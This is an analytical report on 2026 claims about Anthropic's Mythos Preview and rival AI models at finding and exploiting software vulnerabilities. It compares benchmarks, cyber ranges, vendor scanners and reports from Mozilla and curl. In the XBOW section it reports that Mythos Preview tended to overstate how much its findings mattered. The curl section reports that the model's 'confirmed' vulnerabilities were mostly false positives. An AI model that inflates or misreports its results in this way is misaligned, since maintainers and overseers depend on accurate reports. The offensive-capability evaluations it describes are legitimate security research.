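| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | B− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Not tested | C+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | 2 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 of 3 | F |

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and 10 of them contain flaws. A tool that catches every flaw but also flags two-thirds of the sound functions would produce 10 true reports and about 6,660 false ones. At ten minutes per report, checking them all would take about 28 weeks of full-time work.

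The real rate would probably be lower, because most functions look less suspicious than one whose serious flaw was only recently fixed. Fort also thought his prompt had pushed the models to report something. But flaws are so rare that even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 100 false reports for the 10 real ones.

GPT-OSS-120b looks like an exception, since it made no mistakes on either version, but three runs are too few to be sure. A model that wrongly flagged the repaired code 60% of the time would still get all three runs right about one time in 16.

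Fort replied that the false alarms were why the surrounding system mattered. That is reasonable, because a second check can remove most of them. If it threw out 95% of the false reports and kept nine of the ten real ones, the reviewer would have 333 false reports to read instead of 6,660. But the first study included no such check, whereas Anthropic's testers had let their model run the program.

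### What happens when a model gets the whole file

On 17 April the code-scanning company Semgrep published *Needles and haystacks* (2026), an experiment that gave models less help. Semgrep ran five models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, eight times each on every flaw. It gave them the entire file that contained the flaw and told them to find the vulnerability.

None of the 80 runs produced a completely correct finding, though some came close. The models mentioned the right function in 11 of 40 runs on OpenBSD and 10 of 40 on FreeBSD, usually after naming some other supposed bug as the main problem. Opus 4.6 got to the right FreeBSD function in seven of its eight runs after correcting itself, but missed the OpenBSD one every time.

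Semgrep then gave the models only the faulty function, as AISLE had done, and they improved sharply. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the right FreeBSD function and part of how the flaw worked in all eight runs. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 identified at least two of the flaw's three parts every time. But the five models identified the part that Semgrep labelled "w", apparently for wraparound, in only four of their 40 runs on the isolated OpenBSD function. If "w" does mean wraparound, AISLE's hint had supplied the part that models most often missed without it.

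Semgrep concluded that none of the models found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints". That is a little harsh. To get the top score for FreeBSD, a model had to give particular details about the size of the overflow, and a maintainer could have used some of the answers that fell short. Semgrep also did not compare these models with Mythos Preview, which had about a thousand runs on OpenBSD as a whole. A model that finds a flaw once in 20 attempts on average has about a two-in-three chance of missing it eight times in a row, and a cheap model may still be worth running 20 times.

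Vidoc Security, another security company, got a much better result from Opus 4.6. Its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a scaffold in which the model divided a file into chunks and a separate copy of the model examined each one. The copies could look at other files to check suspected flaws. Opus 4.6 found both the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws in all three runs. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw every time but never found the OpenBSD flaw. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

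The same model had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs, so dividing the file probably made much of the difference. This supports AISLE's argument about scaffolds better than AISLE's first study did, because the model chose the divisions itself. It supports the argument about cheap models less strongly, because Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's best model before Mythos Preview. Vidoc Security also started with files known to contain flaws. The FreeBSD file had 42 chunks, and the company did not report how many false alarms came from the other 41.

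Vidoc's models did less well on two other flaws that Anthropic had published. They found suspicious code in FFmpeg but not the bug. In wolfSSL, a library for secure connections, the closest run found a missing check on the length of some data. The real flaw was that the library did not check whether a certificate's signing method suited the key. A maintainer who fixed only what the model had reported would have left the library open to forged certificates.

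Neither company tried to build an exploit. Both also sell systems that surround AI models with other tools, and both concluded that customers needed such systems.

### AISLE's scanner

AISLE's follow-up addressed some of the objections to its first study. In *System Over Model*, Fort described nano-analyzer, a scanner of about 1,700 lines of code that AISLE released for anyone to use. A cheap model writes a briefing on each file, uses it to look for flaws, and then reviews its findings in several rounds, searching the rest of the code for evidence. The scanner never runs the program it examines.

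Fort gave the scanner the 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model OpenAI was selling in that series, found the flaw in two of three runs, and GPT-OSS-120b found it in all three. Across six models, the scanner found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in one of 18 runs on the repaired file.

Half of these models were new to the test, so the fall from 12 false alarms to one exaggerates the scanner's effect. The three models tested both times raised four false alarms in nine runs on the isolated function and one in nine runs with the scanner. But they also found the real flaw less often, in six of nine runs instead of all nine. The scanner's review stage removed most of the false alarms but also led to some misses, though the models also had much more code to read. The count covers only this one flaw, so it leaves out any false reports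 about the rest of the file.

Fort also ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. Hundreds of findings remained after the automatic review. He ranked them by the scanner's confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with AI coding assistants. Several were real, unfixed bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one in the same part of the system as Anthropic's showcase flaw, and the project's security team began investigating another that was about 26 years old. AISLE spent less than $100 on the models for all of this work, including a similar scan of OpenBSD.

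This is good evidence that a cheap model can find new bugs in a large operating system without anyone pointing it to the right function, but it does not fully replicate Anthropic's results. Fort reported detecting the showcase FreeBSD flaw in tests on the file that held it, not in the scan of the entire kernel. He argued that a larger scan would give the same result because the scanner treats every file separately. He is probably right about detection, but the flaw would also have had to rank among the 30 or 40 findings that he reviewed. He did not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw again.

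Fort contrasted the scanner's detection of the FreeBSD flaw with a price "in the tens of thousands of dollars" for Anthropic's work, but Anthropic's $20,000 figure was for a search of OpenBSD. His $100 figure also excludes the time people spent reviewing the findings and writing reports.

An outside test suggests how much reviewing may be needed. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security trainer clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 files from the part of FreeBSD that contained the flaw. Neither model reported the flaw on the first try. Gemma 4 hallucinated a safety check that was not in the code, while GPT-OSS-20b spotted the flaw but rejected it after two of its three reviews were uncertain. On repeated runs over the single file, Gemma 4 found the flaw all 17 times. GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived 11 of 14 repeated reviews.

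The false alarms were harder to eliminate. In Gemma's first run, the scanner marked 30 findings as valid. When clearbluejar checked them all against the code, only one was a real defect, and it was not the flaw the test was meant to find. An extra stage that checked whether an attacker could reach the faulty code cut the 30 findings to five. When clearbluejar separately fed in the showcase flaw, that stage kept it in all five tests. The experiments cost about $12 in total.

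So AISLE was right that a better scaffold can get much more out of the same model. But the person who added the filtering stage already knew which flaw it had to keep. Someone searching for an unknown flaw has to decide how strict to make the filter, and cannot tell whether it has discarded the important report.

### AISLE's claim to match Mythos

In June, Fort wrote in *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE's full commercial system matched Mythos at finding zero-days and sometimes beat it. He cited the software projects' own public credits. FreeBSD's notices from late March and April credited AISLE and Anthropic with three flaws each, and AISLE found its three after FreeBSD had fixed Anthropic's showcase bug. An April security release of OpenSSL, the encryption library, credited AISLE with five flaws and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had also reported, 63 days earlier.

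Outsiders can check these credits, so they are better evidence than AISLE's description of its own product. They show that Mythos Preview was not the only AI system finding serious flaws in well-tested software, but not that AISLE's system is equally good, because the counts also depend on how long each company searched and which projects it chose. AISLE had been working on OpenSSL since 2025. Its commercial system can also use a range of models, so its results don't necessarily show what small models can do.

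Fort did not claim to match Mythos at writing exploits, and said defenders often don't need exploits because they can fix a flaw without knowing how someone would attack it. That is a fair argument about which product a defender should buy, but Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back largely because of what attackers could do with it, and AISLE did not test that.

AISLE's founders included people who had worked at Anthropic, according to FinTech Global's *AISLE emerges from stealth with AI-native cyber platform*. The company had an obvious interest in these comparisons, but it also reported the 12 false alarms in 18 runs.

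### Bruce Schneier's assessment

Bruce Schneier was among the critics who relied on AISLE's study. In the video interview *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* (2026), he said Anthropic was convincing people the model was an "amazing step change in capability" when the evidence so far suggested it might not be. The summary beside the video also describes many smaller models as "just as capable", which goes well beyond what AISLE found.

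Schneier's written view was more favourable to Anthropic. In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier (2026) wrote on 13 April that the new models were more sophisticated at attacks. He said they could write effective exploits without human involvement, combine several memory errors and do more from a single prompt, with less need for an elaborate scaffold. He cited AISLE's replication, but distinguished finding a vulnerability from turning it into an attack.

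Four days later, Schneier posted on his blog, Schneier on Security, an essay he and David Lie had written for the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*. They called Anthropic's examples "a highlight reel" and complained that the company had not said how often the model wrongly flagged sound code. They noted that when researchers tested similar models, the ones that caught nearly every real bug also reported nonexistent flaws in repaired code. This finding closely matches AISLE's update of 9 April.

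The complaint was justified, but the comparison is weak evidence about Mythos Preview. AISLE had tested small models that could not run the code, whereas Mythos Preview could test suspected bugs before reporting them. Outside firms later confirmed about 94% of the Anthropic findings they reviewed, but they saw only findings that had passed Anthropic's filters. The rate of false alarms in Mythos Preview's raw output, which Schneier and Lie had asked about, is therefore still unknown.

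They also worried about software unlike anything in the model's training data, such as medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. They argued that Mythos Preview might do poorly on such software by itself, yet be dangerous if used by an attacker who knew the field. They wanted academics and specialists to have access, as well as the fifty or so organisations Anthropic had chosen.

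Schneier and Lie wrote that "none of this is an indictment of Anthropic", and called the company's decision to withhold the model "evidence of seriousness". They mainly objected to a private company deciding alone whose systems to protect first. They called for independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil society researchers. Their argument does not depend on AISLE's study, and it is stronger if Mythos Preview is as capable as Anthropic said.

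Schneier reportedly advises AISLE, though the report is based on a LinkedIn listing. His essay with Lie cites AISLE without mentioning any connection. Fort quoted Schneier's praise for AISLE in June and introduced him only as a "legendary security researcher". If Schneier does advise the company, he should have told readers when he cited its work, and they have reason to treat his endorsement as not fully independent.

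## How Mythos Preview compared with other models in tests

AISLE tested cheap models on a few well-known bugs. Other organisations gave Mythos Preview and its rivals the same tasks, which is a better way to judge whether the model was a leap or continued an existing trend. Some found a wide gap in performance and others a narrow one, mostly because they measured different skills.

### The AI Security Institute's simulated attacks

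Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. It published its results for Mythos Preview on 13 April, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which a model must find a hidden piece of text to prove that it has broken in. Mythos Preview solved the expert-level puzzles 73% of the time. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them.

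AISI also tested models on a cyber range, a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16.

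An average gain of six steps out of 32 looks like ordinary progress, but going from never taking over the network to doing so three times in ten looks like a leap. The average is better for following a trend, but an attacker cares more about taking over the network.

AISI had put the model inside the network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, the usual security tools were missing, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is little evidence of its skill with industrial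 systems.

In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better on that range, because two equally good models would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result also favors Mythos Preview, since no other model had finished that range.

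According to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, some testers had used an early internal version of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5 in ability. The participants in Project Glasswing received a much stronger version. AISI's April results therefore probably understated the abilities of the model Anthropic was withholding, and people who said GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview were often right about the version whose results they had seen.

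AISI also estimated how long a task each model could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February it had calculated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. It could not rank them precisely either, because its test had become too easy. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed a limit on how much text it could process.

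### The case for steady progress

Cal Newport based his argument mainly on CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 old vulnerabilities. The model reads a description of each flaw and has to write an input that crashes the program. Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, which Newport called "solid incremental progress more than a nightmarish leap". Marcus had reached a similar conclusion. The gap may be smaller than Newport thought, because Epoch AI uses a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6.

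However, percentage points understate progress near the top of a scale. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so the highest realistic score is about 95%. Mythos Preview scored 12 points below that ceiling, while Opus 4.6 was 28 points below it by its original score, or 21 by its revised one. Mythos Preview therefore eliminated roughly half of the remaining avoidable failures. That is a substantial improvement, but still one that might be expected from a new model.

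The bigger problem is that CyberGym measures whether a model can reproduce a known flaw by causing a crash, while Anthropic's main worry was that the model could go on to exploit the flaw. Anthropic has since dropped CyberGym from its system cards because models were scoring too close to the maximum.

Newport also pointed out that language models had been exploiting vulnerabilities for years. He cited a 2024 study in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of the vulnerabilities it was given, while GPT-3.5 exploited almost none. The study is good evidence that the skill was not new in April 2026. But a success rate like this means little unless we know how hard the targets were, since much newer models still fail almost completely on harder ones.

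Anthropic's system card included its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for general ability. Claude models had followed a clear trend line on this index until Mythos Preview rose above it. As Zvi recounts in *Claude Mythos #3*, the writer Ramez Naam put the scores on the same scale as other companies' models and found no acceleration in the field as a whole. In his comparison, Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether that comparison meant anything.

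Zvi thought it did, but he preferred to compare Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models. He reasoned that Mythos Preview probably shared any weaknesses that had lowered their scores on this index, so its rise was a real break. He attributed this mainly to size, since Anthropic had worked out how to train a much larger model usefully.

An index of general ability cannot settle an argument about hacking, because a model could be average overall and exceptional at writing exploits. Marcus came close to making this point when he called the model "tuned to particular things, not a giant advance towards general intelligence", in a remark that Zvi quotes. The remark is a reasonable objection to Friedman, who had written of superintelligence arriving early, but not to a warning about software security.

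Scott Alexander also objected to the idea of a leap, arguing that it is always possible to "make any continuous progress sound discontinuous by converting it into a worse benchmark". He noted that scores on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, had risen from 17% to 100% over eighteen months, and that people had remarked on the progress along the way.

His point applies especially well to exploits, which require several steps in a row. If a model gets each step of a five-step exploit right half the time, it will complete about 3% of its attempts. A better model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 33%. Steady improvement at each step therefore looks like a sudden jump in finished exploits. The jump still matters, because an attacker cannot do much with an unfinished one.

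### XBOW's two verdicts

XBOW, which sells automated penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), had early access to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It runs its AI agents on open-source web applications, frozen at versions with known vulnerabilities, and counts how many of those vulnerabilities the agents miss. On 23 April, Ziegler (2026) reported in *GPT-5.5* that the new OpenAI model missed 10%, compared with 18% for Opus 4.6 and 40% for GPT-5. He described the new model as "rather comparable" to Mythos Preview and stressed that anyone could use GPT-5.5.

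XBOW was allowed to publish its Mythos Preview results on 12 May. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) called the model "a major advance". Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both could read the website's source code. If the 42% applies to the 18% miss rate reported for Opus 4.6 in April, Mythos Preview missed about 10%, the same as GPT-5.5. The two posts may not describe exactly the same test, but Ziegler wrote that the difference from GPT-5.5 was "less pronounced" than the difference from Opus 4.6.

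XBOW's results suggest that Mythos Preview was a large advance over Anthropic's previous model and a much smaller one over OpenAI's next model. It was the most accurate model XBOW had tested for a given number of output tokens, but it was not the best for a given amount of money. Ziegler thought it was often better to let GPT-5.5 work for longer.

Mythos Preview was strongest at reading code. When XBOW gave the models only the source code, without access to the live website, every model did worse, but Mythos Preview's results declined least. It also found real flaws in V8's internal sandbox, where XBOW's earlier attempts had produced many reports but no correct ones. Its judgement was less impressive, and it tended to overstate how much its findings mattered in practice, which fits the gap between Claude's severity ratings and those of software maintainers. When asked whether a script was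 safe to run against a customer's site, it was right 77.8% of the time, slightly less often than Opus 4.6.

Ziegler concluded that a powerful model needs a system like XBOW's around it. That conclusion favors XBOW's business, though his figures also show a cheaper model from a rival of Anthropic doing well, and XBOW can use any of these models.

### Building exploits against a working defence

Two academic benchmarks published in May tested whether a model can turn a known flaw into an attack, which CyberGym did not test. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) used 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Each model received the vulnerable code and the patch that repaired it, so it did not have to find the flaw. The model had three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt.

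Lee and Brumley also gave credit for partial progress. A model first had to trigger the flaw, then gain control over memory inside V8's sandbox, then reach memory outside it, and finally run code of its choosing. A program checked each stage, using secrets that changed every time, so a model could not pass by claiming success or by memorising an address. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage in its best attempts.

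| Model | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Access outside the sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex tool | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
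| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |

In a second version of the test, the software prompted models to keep going or to wrap up. In that version, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws, and GPT-5.5 did so on none. Cheng and colleagues got their figure of 21 by combining the two versions. They reported that the best rival result on the public scoreboard was two.

Mythos Preview did better at every stage, as expected from Alexander's argument, but the gap was widest in escaping the sandbox. Mythos Preview gained control inside the sandbox on 35 flaws and access outside it on 21. GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 13, presumably among the easier ones, and access outside it on two. Accumulated small improvements do not fully explain that difference.

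Cost does not explain Mythos Preview's lead either. Three attempts at each of the 41 flaws cost about $25,000 with Mythos Preview, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited. GPT-5.5, using the Codex tool, cost about $1,200 in total and exploited one flaw, so its cost per success was similar. But Mythos Preview exploited that same flaw in all three attempts, at a median cost of $43. Lee and Brumley found that the weaker models usually stalled far from any common point in their budget, so more turns alone would probably not have been enough.

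This test, like the Firefox one, covers only part of an attack, because running code in V8 is like taking over one browser tab. The flaws were also public, so a model might have memorised existing exploits. In at least one case, though, Mythos Preview went beyond what was public by building an exploit that worked almost every time, when the known ones worked only some of the time. According to Cheng and colleagues, Lee had once privately discussed the plan it used with the developer of an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex.

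Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. They published the transcripts for the public models but not for Mythos Preview, so outsiders can't check the Mythos Preview results themselves. Outsiders have to rely on the two academics' verification, which is still better than relying on Anthropic alone.

The second benchmark, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), covers more software, with 898 vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. For each vulnerability, the model received an input that triggered the flaw and had two hours to turn it into a working exploit, with the standard defences switched off. An AI judge then checked whether the model had used the intended flaw.

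| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 |
| Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |

Mythos Preview scored highest overall, but GPT-5.5 exploited nearly twice as many kernel flaws. The two-hour limit may have held Mythos Preview back more, as it used an average of 102 minutes per task, compared with 70 for GPT-5.5. Neither came close to a perfect score, but not all the flaws can be exploited. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that 60% to 70% of them are probably exploitable with the defences off. On that estimate, Mythos Preview succeeded on about 27% of the possible tasks and GPT-5.5 on about 21%.

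Mythos Preview exploited ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic usually compared it with, but only three times as many as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Much of the apparent leap in April was Anthropic catching up in an area where its own models had been weak. Naam's findings on general ability are consistent with this.

On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues used both benchmarks to argue that Mythos Preview was "a step-change over previous frontier models". They wrote that it "consistently outperforms" every other model tested, which is true of the totals but not of the kernel flaws. They called it one of only two models that could often exploit the kernel, but did not mention in the text of their post that the other model had done better.

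They also ran their own test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The models had to find and exploit 12 contracts that real thieves had attacked since the start of 2026. In simulation, Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next model, and was the only one to exploit every contract. The dollar total is less precise than it looks, because one or two rich contracts out of 12 can decide the ranking. The published chart also covers only Anthropic's models, so it is evidence of progress at Anthropic rather than of a lead over OpenAI.

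### Why the tests disagree

In the benchmark with V8's sandbox off, Mythos Preview exploited 38 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 27. In the one with the sandbox on, Mythos Preview exploited 18, while GPT-5.5 exploited none, or one when using OpenAI's own tool. The benchmarks used different flaws, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the results suggest that Mythos Preview's main advantage was in getting past a defence that stopped the other models.

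Most of the evidence that Mythos Preview was an "incremental" advance came from tests that did not require a model to turn a memory bug into a working exploit. CyberGym requires only that the model crash the program. XBOW's benchmark uses web applications, which do not usually require an attacker to manipulate memory. AISI's ranges test whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network. These are all real hacking skills, and GPT-5.5 was close behind Mythos Preview on most of them. A company worried about its website or office network could reasonably have seen little difference between the two models.

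Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single score. In June it estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Because the intervals overlap, the combined score is weaker evidence than ExploitBench that Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5. It does indicate that Mythos Preview was probably ahead of the trend.

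Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model attacks known flaws. Epoch AI could not find a good public test of finding unknown flaws on which the best models did not already score near the maximum, and it thought earlier models were already very good at finding them. It concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits but an uncertain one in finding vulnerabilities, whereas Anthropic had claimed a leap in both. Newport had asked how much better the model was at finding vulnerabilities, and his scepticism on that question holds up fairly well.

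### How long the lead lasted

GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Anthropic's announcement and was roughly level with Mythos Preview on XBOW's web tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5, released on 9 June, was the first model to clearly beat Mythos Preview at building exploits. The Decoder reported that it scored 78% on ExploitBench, counting partial progress, compared with 69% for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8, a cheaper Anthropic model, scored 40%. Anthropic charged 60% less for Mythos 5 than for Mythos Preview, which weakened the argument that such models were too expensive to matter.

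With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI largely caught up with Mythos Preview on 26 June, 80 days after Anthropic announced it. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* quotes OpenAI's comparison table, which gives Sol 73.5% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview 74.2%. The Mythos Preview figure is higher than The Decoder's because the test has several scoring methods. OpenAI counted whatever Sol achieved in any of five attempts. If the figure for Mythos Preview came from three attempts, as in Lee and Brumley's main results, the comparison slightly favours Sol.

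Outside testers also found that Sol and Mythos Preview had similar scores. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, AISI found that Sol finished The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for the newer version of Mythos Preview. The card lists 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, but AISI reported 3 of 10 in May. On a set of long attack scenarios from the security company Irregular, Sol averaged 28%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%.

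In *GPT-5.6*, Zvi judged from the card that Sol was a substantial improvement on GPT-5.5 but "still short of Mythos". One reason to agree is that Sol never produced a complete exploit when OpenAI let it search for new flaws in widely used, well-defended software for days at a time. Carlini and colleagues had said that Mythos Preview could find and fully exploit new flaws in web browsers. But each company reported on its own model and used its own targets, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the shared tests.

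By September, the best scores on the Firefox test were close to the maximum. The table combines results that Anthropic published on 1 September with earlier results for Mythos Preview. The middle column shows results from Anthropic's own test, in which a model has to find a new flaw in open-source programs without hints.

| Model | Found a flaw in open-source software | Full exploit in the Firefox test |
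|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 72.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 88.4% |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 98.0% |

All four models found flaws at about the same rate, but they differed widely in how often they could build an exploit. Epoch AI had drawn the same distinction in June. In this test, Opus 5, from Anthropic's less powerful line, had caught up with Mythos Preview at finding flaws but remained well behind at exploiting them.

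Whether Mythos Preview was "unprecedented" depends on the models that came before it, not on later rivals. The word is fair for finishing AISI's range, which no earlier model had done, and for running its own code in V8, which none of the other models in Lee and Brumley's main test could do. It is not fair for finding vulnerabilities or for AI hacking in general, because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were already doing both.

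Rival models show that the ability did not depend on anything only Anthropic had. If progress had stayed on Epoch AI's old trend line, other companies would have needed until about November to reach Mythos Preview's level. OpenAI got very close by the end of June, which was also sooner than two other estimates suggested. Sacks had guessed in April that Chinese open-weight models were about six months behind, and Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models at this level would be widely available in 6 to 12 months.

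## What software maintainers and defenders found

Most of the shared tests used known flaws, but software maintainers could judge how many new flaws the model found in their own code and whether they mattered. Two projects reached nearly opposite verdicts. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published on 21 April, the Firefox team credited an early version of Mythos Preview with identifying 271 vulnerabilities that the team had fixed in Firefox 150. Three weeks later, the lead developer of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, reported that the model had found one vulnerability in curl.

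### The dispute over Mozilla's 271

On the day of the announcement, Mozilla (2026) also published its security advisory for Firefox 150, which lists the fixed flaws by CVE number. Davi Ottenheimer counted 41 entries, of which only three credited people "using Claude from Anthropic". In flyingpenguin's *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers* (2026), he pointed out that the announced total of 271 flaws was about 90 times the number credited to Claude users. In February, Mozilla had announced 22 flaws found with Opus 4.6 and credited Anthropic in the same number of entries.

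Ottenheimer considered whether the missing bugs were in three grouped entries, each covering many memory errors. He ruled this out because those entries credited Mozilla's engineers and fuzzing team and did not mention Anthropic.

But the bugs were in those entries. Mozilla explained in May that it groups the bugs its own staff find, while a bug reported by an outsider normally gets its own entry. Mozilla's engineers had run Mythos Preview themselves, so the advisory credited them. Two of the engineers who wrote the explanation, Brian Grinstead and Christian Holler, are credited in all three groups. The groups cover 316 bugs (154, 55 and 107), of which 271 came from Mythos Preview and the rest from fuzzing, manual inspection and other models.

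The three entries that mention Claude are for bugs that Anthropic's researchers had sent to Mozilla a couple of months earlier, and they are not part of the 271. The February figures matched because Anthropic had also reported the February bugs from outside Mozilla.

Mozilla also broke down all 423 security bugs it fixed in April. It gave only a rough three-way split for some of them, so three of the figures below are approximate.

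| How the bug was found | Bugs fixed in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Ottenheimer's other objection, that not all 271 may be vulnerabilities, is stronger. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low, which counters the early inference in SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* that many were probably minor. However, Mozilla generally rates a bug as high based on how the program crashes. It does not build an exploit, but assumes that an attacker could use the bug with enough effort. In its advisory, Mozilla is more cautious about the grouped bugs and presumes only that "some of these" could have been exploited. Even a high-rated bug usually does not get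 an attacker past Firefox's sandbox.

The model therefore found many faults worth repairing, but the count does not show that all 271 could be used to break into a computer.

### How much of the jump was due to the model

Mozilla fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The first increase came before Mozilla announced any results from Mythos Preview, while it was working with Opus 4.6.

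Mozilla attributed the improvement to better models and better techniques for using them. After receiving Anthropic's first bug reports in February, its engineers built their own scaffold on top of their fuzzing equipment. The model could write a test case, run it and discard any suspected bug it could not reproduce. Many copies worked in parallel on different files. Mozilla started with Opus 4.6, which already found an "impressive amount" of unknown flaws, and later switched to Mythos Preview.

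In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that Mozilla had found over ten times as many vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6. The ratio is correct, with 271 found using Mythos Preview and 22 using Opus 4.6, but the searches differed in more than the model. Anthropic's researchers had reported the 22, while Mozilla's engineers found the 271 with a larger system and direct knowledge of the code. Mozilla published no comparison of the two models run through the same system for the same time, which would have separated the model's effect from that of the other differences.

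Ottenheimer had also argued that Claude was finding only the kinds of memory error that fuzzers already look for. Mozilla responded by making public 12 bug reports that it would normally have kept private for months. Several describe escapes from the browser's sandbox, which fuzzers seldom find. Another describes a counter that overflowed when a table on a web page had more than 65,535 rows, a bug that fuzzers had missed for years. Mozilla did not say which model had found each bug, so the reports are better evidence about AI models in general than about Mythos Preview.

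Mozilla had already redesigned part of Firefox to block one method of escaping the sandbox, and its logs recorded the models trying that method repeatedly without success. This supports the practitioners who said that good defences still work.

Mozilla called Mythos Preview "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers, though it had seen no bug that an elite human could not have found. Its opinion carries some weight because it had years of experience with such researchers' reports, but it did not test the model against them.

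### One vulnerability in curl

Daniel Stenberg, who has led curl for nearly thirty years, described a much smaller test in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). He had accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation but never received it, so someone who already had access scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code for him. He received the results on 6 May.

Stenberg had expected a long list, but the report gave five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl security team agreed with one, which it rated low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives about behaviour that curl's documentation describes, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, hardly any of which were false positives.

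Stenberg called the April announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and a dozen or more of their findings were vulnerabilities. He acknowledged that those tools had started with easier bugs to find, and said that Mythos Preview might be much better on other software.

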